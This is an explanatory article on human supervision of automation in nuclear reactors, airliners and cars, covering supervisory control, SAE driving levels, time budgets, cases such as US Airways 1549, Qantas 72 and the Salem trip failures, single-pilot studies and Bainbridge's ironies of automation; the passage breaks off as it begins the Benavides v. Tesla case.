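# Human supervision of automation in nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and whether it keeps people in the loop

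## What it means to supervise a machine in a reactor, an airliner or a car

In human supervision of automation, a machine controls a plant or vehicle from moment to moment while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Nuclear power stations and airliners have worked this way for decades, and many new cars now do on at least some roads. The person is there largely because designers cannot foresee everything. Engineers, psychologists and regulators have long disagreed about whether that person can do the job after hours or months in which the machine has needed no help.

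Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. It builds on the control loop, as in cruise control, which measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, opens or closes the throttle, and measures again. Without cruise control, the driver does this by watching the speed and working the accelerator. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defined supervisory control strictly as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators. They also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only condenses readings into a display, or turns a broad command into detailed movements, without reacting to fresh information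 by itself. The operator may not be able to tell the difference, because in both cases everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer.

The term "supervision" comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The simplest mechanical case in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors begin to close. In larger systems, the supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening if necessary, and learning something for the next plan. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at short intervals, but applies lessons to new plans over much longer ones. The work therefore comes in bursts and is more mental than manual.

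Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that nobody supervising a complex, partly autonomous system can be aware of everything happening in it, so the supervisor has to decide how much to trust it. That decision depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little wastes time checking low-level functions and eventually prefers to do the job by hand. The opposite mistake is complacency, which means checking a machine less than its actual failure rate warrants because it has worked well so far.

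### In, on and out of the loop

People have talked about being "out of the loop" with automation since at least 1972, when the phrase appeared in a Goodyear Aerospace patent for directing aircraft by computer. They have not always meant the same thing by it. Some writers put a driver out of the loop as soon as the car does the steering; others reserve the term for a driver who has stopped paying attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, set out to settle the matter. They were a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, and they found at the start that they disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. Their solution was to separate physical control from monitoring:

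- In the loop: the person physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the person monitors the situation without physically controlling the vehicle.
- Out of the loop: the person does not monitor the situation, whether or not he or she is physically controlling the vehicle.

Under the last definition, a driver in an ordinary car with hands on the wheel but mind elsewhere is also out of the loop. Automation removes the physical task that would otherwise keep drawing the driver's attention back, rather than creating the inattention itself.

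Merat and colleagues also count a driver as monitoring only if he or she understands what is going on and how it is likely to develop, including what the automation is doing. This need not take effort, since an experienced driver on a familiar road can be fully in the loop without concentrating hard. The three states have no sharp boundaries. For example, a car that steers itself but lets the driver feel the forces through the wheel keeps that driver partly in the steering loop. The group wrote its definitions for driving, but they also apply fairly well to cockpits and control rooms.

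There is also more than one loop. Merat and colleagues, following a long tradition in traffic psychology, divide driving into three nested tasks. The innermost is steering, braking and accelerating, which needs attention on a scale of milliseconds to seconds. Around it sits manoeuvring, such as changing lanes or getting through a junction, on a scale of seconds to minutes. The outermost is navigating, which takes a decision every few minutes or hours. (These figures describe how often each task needs something done. They do not describe how long a person has in an emergency.)

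A person can leave one of these loops and stay in another. A driver using adaptive cruise control and lane centring has handed over most of the innermost task but still decides when to overtake and which exit to take. Someone obediently following a satnav has given up navigating but still steers by hand. The tasks also affect each other. In a manually driven car, a small steering correction changes which hazards the driver meets next, and wanting to take a particular exit changes how the driver steers. A person who has given up the inner task loses some of the information that made the middle one easy, such as the feel of the road through the wheel and pedals.

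### Who supervises what

In a nuclear plant, licensed operators oversee a process that automatic controllers hold steady. A separate protection system compares readings such as coolant pressure and temperature with fixed limits. If the readings cross a limit, the system trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds without a human decision. Sheridan and Hennessy used the reactor to show how people and machines can split a job. In a serious fault, electronics trigger the rods and the emergency injection of coolant, and the operators then take the follow-up actions. The operators manage milder faults entirely by themselves.

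The follow-up is serious work because a tripped reactor still makes heat. Radioactive decay in the fuel gives off several per cent of full power just after the trip and dies away slowly, so water has to keep moving through the core. The automatic trip handles only the fast part of the emergency, leaving the crew to do the slower work that follows. In 1984, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, it was commonly believed that a human supervisor was far better than any computer at steering a complex process through unusual conditions, partly because nobody could write down the equations for conditions nobody had foreseen. That belief is a poor guide to what computers can do now, but it explains why designers left unusual conditions to the crew.

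An airliner normally has two pilots. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The pilots enter the route into the flight management system, a computer that works out the path and sends it to the autopilot. The crew can therefore hand over much of the navigating as well as the steering, which ordinary cruise control does not allow. The pilots choose the modes, check that the aircraft does what they intended, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows which mode is active and, in some cases, when one mode replaces another, such as when the aircraft levels off at its assigned altitude after a climb.

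In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher who holds an airline pilot's certificate, uses the example of a coffee machine to explain what supervising automation requires of pilots. Setting the machine's timer and going to bed is easy, because nobody needs to care what it does overnight. Supervising it through the night would require some indication of its state, training in the exact order of its states, and perhaps an alarm clock set to ring just before each change. Barshi thinks the designers of flight management systems attempted roughly this, and that airlines put enormous effort into the training. He says aviation still struggles to get pilots from on the loop to in the loop at the right moment.

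SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that carmakers and regulators use, classifies driving automation by which of the nested driving tasks the machine performs. Level 2 covers the innermost task, steering and controlling speed, and a limited ability to react to other traffic. Levels 3 and 4 cover the two inner tasks completely. No level includes the outermost task, deciding where to go.

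| Level | What the machine does | What the driver must do | If the machine cannot carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system throughout, and correct the system when it errs | The driver takes over at once |
| 3 | All the driving, under set conditions | Stay ready for an alert or an obvious fault | The system issues a request and drives on for at least several seconds |
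| 4 | All the driving, under set conditions | Nothing | The system brings the car to a safe stop, if one is needed |

At Level 2 the driver has to detect trouble. The car may drift towards a barrier without any alert because its designers did not build the system to handle that stretch of road. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, summarises the level as "You drive, you monitor". Under a UN regulation on driver assistance, the driver remains responsible because the system does not completely take over the driving task.

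That remains true however capable the system is. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes a Mercedes system that can drive a whole urban trip. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road throughout, even though the car does nearly everything.

At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must be "receptive", which SAE International illustrates with a fire alarm that a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. If a Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene that it cannot get past, it alerts the driver and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the driver is then supposed to take the wheel and steer around the wreck. A blown tyre also counts as a signal, even without an alert, because the driver can feel the car pull to one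 side. In Merat and colleagues' terms, such a driver is out of the loop by design. They doubted that this would always be so in practice, and suggested that a driver may have to stay on the loop to be ready for a request to take over.

At Level 4, the passenger doesn't have to supervise the car, at least within the system's set conditions. The car deals with its own failures, and its designers may bar the passenger from taking over if that lowers the risk of a crash. People may still help from a distance, for example by looking through the car's cameras and confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for systems that handle all driving tasks (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require such a system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

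The levels describe what a driver is supposed to do, which is not always what the driver does. The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states that a driver's "role" means the role the design expects. A driver who fails to watch the road while the car keeps its distance from the one ahead still has the role of driver. By this definition, a person asleep in a Level 2 car is still its supervisor, even though that person is out of the loop and nobody is supervising the car.

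### The time budget

For a supervisor to be of any use in an emergency, there has to be enough time. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the moment when action is too late, meaning the last moment at which an action can still take effect and prevent the harm. The supervisor can help only if

time budget > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine or plant to respond.

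A car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, will reach a stationary lorry that comes into view 180 metres ahead in 6 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in a little over 2 seconds without braking. That leaves the driver slightly less than 4 seconds to see the lorry, realise that the car is not slowing for it, decide what to do and get a foot on the brake. A driver who was reading a message has to do all of this in that time, including the part that a driver watching the road would have done before the lorry came into view.

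The sum is a simplification, because people overlap the steps and sometimes brake before they have understood what is happening. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee that the person will do the right thing. But the condition does show what a designer can change. Earlier warning or lower speed increases the time available. Better displays and training reduce the time the person needs, and automatic action removes the human steps from the sum.

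The time a person has to intervene differs greatly between the three sectors. In cars it is a matter of seconds. The "several seconds" of a Level 3 request is the minimum the system must allow, not a measure of how long drivers need. In aircraft the time ranges from seconds, close to the ground or in a sudden upset, to minutes at cruising height, where the aircraft can lose a lot of height before the situation becomes irrecoverable. In reactors it is often tens of minutes, because the protection system handles the first moments and large volumes of water take time to heat up. These figures are rough, and each sector has exceptions.

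Having plenty of time to respond does not help a supervisor who never notices the problem. Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed off its route for hours in 1983 before a Soviet fighter shot it down. Barshi thinks part of the cause was probably that the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had never switched from "heading mode" to "navigation mode". The crew had ample time to turn back but no noticeable sign that anything was wrong. He argues that this is why automation that goes wrong silently is the hardest kind to supervise.

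### Four views of the arrangement

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to build. The safeguard view is that a trained and well-supported supervisor is a working layer of protection who catches faults no designer thought of. The nominal-supervision view is that supervisors of reliable automation are often in the loop in name only. Its classic source is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away the practice they would need for them. The no-reliance view is that engineers should build systems so that safety never depends on a fast human response. A reactor's automatic trip already removes that dependence for the first moments of an accident. The active-control view is that the person should keep controlling while the machine stands by to correct or rescue. Automatic emergency braking, for example,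 intervenes only for a moment, and SAE International does not class it as driving automation because the driver's role does not change.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether people can keep watching a machine that hardly ever fails, since a supervisor whose attention has drifted uses up the time available to respond just noticing the problem. Another is how long drivers, pilots and reactor crews take to intervene, and the answer could well favour one view in a control room and another on a motorway. A third is whether they keep their skills, because a pilot who seldom flies by hand, or a driver who seldom steers, may notice a problem in time and still do the wrong thing. Accident records bear on all these questions, but they are skewed because a crew that catches a fault early leaves far fewer records than a crew that does not.

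## The case that a trained supervisor is a working safeguard

People who hold the safeguard view rely on a trained crew to deal with failures that no designer foresaw. Pilots' associations hold this view most openly. The Air Line Pilots Association in North America and the European Cockpit Association have campaigned against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. Many regulators also seem to hold this view, judging by their rules.

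EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations) (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) says one of the main reasons is that a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people as a small aircraft. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, and then keep requalifying. In an emergency, the NRC allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions, with a senior operator's approval, if nothing within those conditions would protect the public adequately. This suggests that the NRC considers operators a real safeguard.

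On this view, a trained supervisor can be a working safeguard even if people aren't naturally good at watching machines. Selection keeps out people who are unfit for the work, training speeds up the response to known emergencies, and written procedures mean the crew don't have to rely on memory under stress. A second person catches slips the first has missed. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, reads out the checklists and speaks up if something looks wrong.

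### Three rescues, timed

On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. The Airbus A320 was some 2,800 feet up and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what followed from the cockpit recordings:

| Time after the bird strike | What the crew did |
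|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The captain turned on the engine ignition |
| 10 seconds | He started the auxiliary power unit, an extra source of electricity |
| 12 seconds | He took the controls from the first officer |
| 17 seconds | He called for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 54 seconds | He told the controller they might end up in the Hudson River |
| 2 minutes 10 seconds | He ruled out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
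| 3 minutes 32 seconds | The aircraft touched down on the river |

All 155 people aboard survived. Airbus had written a checklist for the loss of both engines, but it was meant for failures above 20,000 feet, because Airbus aircraft spend most of their time high up. These engines failed at a lower height, and the crew never reached the last two of the checklist's three parts. Training still helped, because the first officer had just finished his course on the aircraft and knew at once that this was one of the few failures for which pilots use the paper handbook instead of the instructions on the screen.

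Investigators later tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In a simulator in Toulouse, fully briefed pilots turned for an airport the moment the engines failed, and they landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs. The investigators then flew one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a crew would need to recognise the problem and choose a course of action, and the pilot did not make it back. One run is weak evidence by itself, but the briefed pilots failed in nearly half their runs even when they turned at once, so it seems unlikely that a surprised crew would have had good odds. The investigation papers, as reported in CBS News' *NTSB*, described ditching as the better choice in the circumstances.

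The A320's flight computers also helped. In the last 150 feet, they limited how far the captain could raise the nose, which protected the aircraft from a stall. He was so overloaded that he had trouble holding his intended speed, and the aircraft met the water at a steeper angle than its certification for ditching assumed. Briefed pilots in the simulator missed the target angle in 11 of 12 attempts, so the miss reflects the certification more than his flying. The NTSB credited the crew's decisions and teamwork with helping people survive, along with the equipment for long flights over water that the aircraft happened to carry and the quick arrival of rescuers. The first ferry reached the aircraft within about four minutes.

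Qantas flight 72 is a better example of a failure that nobody foresaw. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that measure its speed, height and attitude began sending false readings. The flight computers were designed to ignore brief spikes in these readings. When one unit's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But they could not filter out a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, and they pushed the nose down.

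The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that peer review, safety assessment and testing had all missed this weakness. According to its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flaw caused a pitch-down on only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. For those who hold the safeguard view, this is a very clear example of competent designers failing to anticipate a problem.

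It is less clear what the crew could do about it. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier, and the captain was already flying by hand amid a stream of mostly false warnings. In ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, he describes pulling back on his sidestick when the nose dropped. The aircraft seemed not to respond at first, but then it did. It lost 650 feet. The computers' command had lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first.

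Once the aircraft began to pitch down, no human could have prevented the first drop. The crew might have had time to switch off the faulty unit in the two minutes before, but it was sending false speed and angle readings to the computers as valid data, and Airbus wrote a procedure for that only afterwards. The crew's main contribution was to keep control and, because they could not rule out another pitch-down, divert to Learmonth, where they landed about 50 minutes after the first. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate but thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, so it would be an overstatement to say that the pilots saved the aircraft from its computers.

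On 25 February 1983, operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic system failed to do so. Unit 1 was running at 12 per cent power when the water in a steam generator fell low enough to trigger a reactor trip. The signal should have opened two circuit breakers, either of which would have cut the power holding up the control rods, but neither opened. According to the NRC, the operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later, and the rods went in.

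This is close to the ideal case for a human safeguard. The operators had a clear indication that something was wrong, and the right action was simple and well rehearsed. Running at low power gave them more margin than full power would have. They also had another way to open the breakers. The automatic signal worked through the undervoltage attachment, which NRC's *Issue 75* describes as badly worn because of improper maintenance. The manual switch also worked through a second device, the shunt trip, which was sound.

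Without working hardware, a prompt operator achieves much less. In 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed the buttons for a manual trip, and 76 of the 185 control rods stayed partly out of the core, as Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* relates. ("Scram" is another word for a reactor trip.)

The Salem breakers had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February. The operators tripped the reactor by hand that day, and the investigation that followed concentrated on why they had needed to. Their quick action protected the reactor but also hid the failure of the automatic trip. Nobody noticed it, so the plant started up again with the same defective breakers.

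### What the rules required after Salem

The NRC responded with more automation and better maintenance. Its July 1983 letter to every plant, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, dealt with the reliability of trip systems and with plant management. (An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) Among other things, the letter required plants of Salem's type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, which the operators' switch already used.

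A permanent rule followed in 1984. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* lists it as section 50.62 of the NRC's regulations. The rule required every pressurised water reactor, the type used at Salem, to have equipment, independent of the trip system, that would automatically start the backup water supply to the steam generators and shut off the turbine. This equipment keeps heat flowing out of the core and limits the rise in pressure if the rods stay up, but it does not stop the chain reaction. Pressurised water reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also needed a second, independent automatic trip. Boiling water reactors needed another way of inserting the rods, a system for injecting boron to absorb neutrons, and an automatic shutdown of the pumps that recirculate water through the core.

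The final rule did not require a second trip system at Salem because its reactor was a Westinghouse design, although an NRC task force had proposed one for Westinghouse plants. According to the NRC's record of a meeting on that proposal, the reviewer W. Kerr asked how new equipment would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and poor management. His question was fair, since badly maintained backup equipment can fail too.

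People who consider a trained supervisor a safeguard can accept all of these changes, because they regard the crew as one layer of protection among several. But the NRC did not treat a successful manual trip as proof that manual trips were enough protection.

### Whether the rescues are a selected sample

Rescues become famous because they succeed. Trained crews were also flying Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, and the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Selected examples can support either side of the argument, so a fair test would count every occasion on which a certain kind of trouble arose, including those that ended badly.

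Such a count exists for flights on which a pilot collapsed or otherwise became unable to fly. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 recorded cases. Charter and other on-demand flying had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with a single pilot.

This answers part of the objection. Nobody picked those 51 flights for their good outcomes, and a second trained person did take over when needed. The comparison between the two groups is rougher, because charter aircraft differ from airliners in equipment and in how they are flown. More importantly, one person was taking over from another in these cases. A colleague slumped over the controls is much easier to recognise than a computer acting on false data, and the surviving pilot usually had a sound aircraft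 to fly. The figures are therefore strong evidence for having a second pilot, but little evidence of how often a crew catches a fault in the automation.

### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Supporters see the cruise as the phase in which the automation needs the least help. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the arrangement would be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty. The researchers, mainly from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two sets of simulator experiments. One set, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flying and system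 failures. The team then compared one-pilot and two-pilot flying in many scenarios, from a fuel leak to a hijacking.

In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". (An eMCO, or extended minimum-crew operation, is the one-pilot cruise.) EASA accepted this and named five areas of concern:

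- Incapacitation. In a simulation study from 1971, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument can match a colleague at this.
- Fatigue and drowsiness. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- Sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes after waking, so the resting pilot may be of limited use in a sudden emergency.
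- Cross-checking. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot had returned.
- Physiological needs. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for two hours or more, with no chance to use the toilet.

If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. The researchers were unsure whether anyone could do this.

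Some results did not count against one-pilot cruising. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a one-pilot stretch, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, but it had few participants. The manufacturers also did not give the researchers details of the systems they planned to install. The conclusion is therefore that nobody has yet shown one-pilot cruising to be as safe as two-pilot cruising, not that it is dangerous. That is enough for a regulator to keep the current rule if it requires proof of equivalent safety before changing it.

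The fatigue result also weakens the case for trained supervisors as a safeguard. If a trained pilot can become bored and drowsy within one stretch of quiet cruising, training alone does not keep a supervisor alert. A second pilot helps by giving the first someone to talk to and by noticing signs of drowsiness.

### The Citation decision

Exemptions from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had existed in some form since 1984, allowed specially trained pilots to fly older Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets' certification requires two pilots. The FAA initially found no data showing that this was less safe. It announced the end of the exemptions in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, published on 28 September 2026.

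The FAA's main reason was that the training behind the exemptions had often failed to meet their conditions. A review begun in 2024 found incomplete records, flight training given in the wrong kind of device, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The providers also had no further involvement with the pilots they had approved, so a pilot might not learn that an exemption had ended. The notice mentions a crash in May 2025 that killed all six people aboard one of these jets. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier, but investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

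The FAA also cited 18 years of accident data. In single-pilot flying, the older Citations had about twice the accident rate of lighter Citations that can qualify for it under their own certification. Both groups had a lone pilot, so the figure does not measure what a second pilot adds. It is also a rate per aircraft, which makes a heavily used fleet look worse than a lightly used one. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, later described the finding differently, telling an industry meeting in October that the single-pilot rate was more than twice the rate for two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That would be much more direct evidence for a second pilot, but it is not the comparison in the notice.

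Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that business aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data. They also complained that the decision punished pilots who had followed the rules along with those who had not. Bedford agreed to keep talking and showed interest in a way for owners to modify an aircraft and get it approved for one pilot. On the published evidence, the case shows more about training than about crew size, and a safeguard that depends on training needs somebody to check that the training took place.

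### AI as an adviser

The American nuclear industry has so far used artificial intelligence mainly to look things up. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for US commercial plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two parts. One answers plain-language questions from regulations, industry guidance and technical reports. The other searches records of past events at plants by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Plants had tried both for six months. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was still in development, with a trial planned for later in the year.

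None of these functions controls the plant. The staff still decide whether an answer applies to their reactor and what to do about it, and licensed operators still run the control room. A tool like this could strengthen the case that trained supervisors are a safeguard, because a crew facing an unfamiliar problem could quickly learn that it had happened at another plant. But if the troubleshooting assistant starts to suggest causes, an engineer who accepts its first suggestion without checking will have handed over part of the diagnosis, even if diagnosis is still officially the engineer's job.

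In aviation, EASA has set out in advance how people and AI should share decisions. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning sorts systems into three levels. At level 1, the AI assists, for example by pointing out an approaching problem or suggesting airports for a diversion, and the pilot decides. At level 2, the human and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions and actions itself while the human oversees it. Level 3 covers more independent systems. The first rules EASA proposed for such AI systems, in November 2025, dealt only with levels 1 and 2.

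After the study of one-pilot cruising, EASA also turned its rulemaking towards better technology for two-pilot cockpits. It describes a future "smart cockpit" that would reduce the crew's workload, monitor their performance and alertness, and detect whether a pilot had become incapacitated. Manufacturers would have to prove that these systems help in ordinary two-pilot flying before EASA would consider them as grounds for a smaller crew.

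## The case that supervisors are in the loop in name only

A pilot who dozes through a quiet stretch of cruise is still officially supervising the aircraft. People who consider such supervision nominal think reliable automation normally produces this gap between the assigned role and what the person does. Most of their arguments go back to *Ironies of Automation*, in which Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

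### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers who want to get rid of operators because they consider them unreliable make mistakes too, and that these errors can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which may be an odd assortment that nobody planned as a job. The operator is usually left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it doesn't work.

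Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge says this skill fades without use, above all the sense of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. He can set the process swinging and then can't easily tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something has already gone wrong.

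Knowledge of how the process works fades in a similar way, because people best remember what they use often. They learn it mainly by trying things and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom teaching. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that later generations would not have their experience. Written procedures can't make up for the missing knowledge because they can't cover everything. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

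The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Someone who has been controlling a process keeps in mind the predictions and decisions he has made about it, rather than the raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has not had time to do this, so he acts on very little information.

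Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, for example by opening a valve wider and wider, until the fault is beyond control.

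The most serious irony Bainbridge identifies is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check them. She called this "an impossible task". The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the person can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to overrule them.

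### What follows from logic and what needs evidence

Parts of this argument hold regardless of human psychology. If designers automate every task they can specify, people are left with the tasks designers can't specify. If an alarm monitors the machine, someone or something still has to monitor the alarm. And a person can't repeat a fast computer's work quickly enough to check it in real time.

Despite these points, a supervisor can be worse than the machine overall and still be useful, provided he or she catches errors that the machine misses. The tasks left to people are those that designers find hard to specify, but a person may find some of them easy. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. For example, a pilot who cannot recompute the flight computer's path can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain.

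A little arithmetic makes the condition clearer. Suppose the machine errs on a fraction p of occasions, and the supervisor catches a fraction c of those errors in time. Suppose also that on a fraction f of the occasions when the machine is right, the supervisor steps in and causes harm. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the supervisor improves safety only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f.

A supervisor who catches half the errors of a machine that errs once in 10,000 occasions prevents about one error in every 20,000 occasions. To reduce harm overall, the supervisor must do harm less often than that. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, the limit falls to about once in 200,000. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the supervisor will also have become worse at catching errors, because there are fewer to practise on.

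How much worse is an empirical question. Her claims that attention lapses, skills fade and the mental picture takes time to build are predictions that vigilance experiments and studies of skill loss can test. The results may differ between a pilot with a colleague beside him and a driver alone in a car. Without such evidence, the logical part of the argument cannot show that supervisors are in the loop in name only.

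Supervisors sometimes intervene and cause harm. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the Three Mile Island accident to argue that people who supervise automation take the blame for failures they only partly control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation. The control room at Three Mile Island gave no direct reading of one critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known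 for weeks about the recurring clog that set off the accident. Newspapers soon blamed the operators, and a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later attributed the accident primarily to human error.

Elish argues that aviation rules, and not only headlines, place the blame on the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot together. If the pilot fails after being given that time, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be considered to have malfunctioned.

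Her main aviation example, the loss of Air France 447, fits her argument less well. By her own account, the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from a fairly simple stall, so it is hard to say that they had little control. But she adds that the automation had left them badly prepared to use that control.

Elish limits the claim to how the public, particularly in America, perceives blame, and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Both the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine or its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame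 mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Courts rule years later, so their decisions show whether that early blame lasts.

### The safety driver in the Uber case

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver employed to watch it was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, as Elish recounts, a preliminary NTSB report described how the software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while the software was driving.

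In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

This comes close to Elish's description but doesn't fully match it, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, and watching the road was her job. Criminal law also focuses on culpable conduct by a particular defendant, which makes it easier to prosecute one inattentive person than a chain of engineering decisions. Still, Vasquez was the only person convicted, and if Bainbridge is right about attention, Uber had given her a job that few people could do well for long.

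### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

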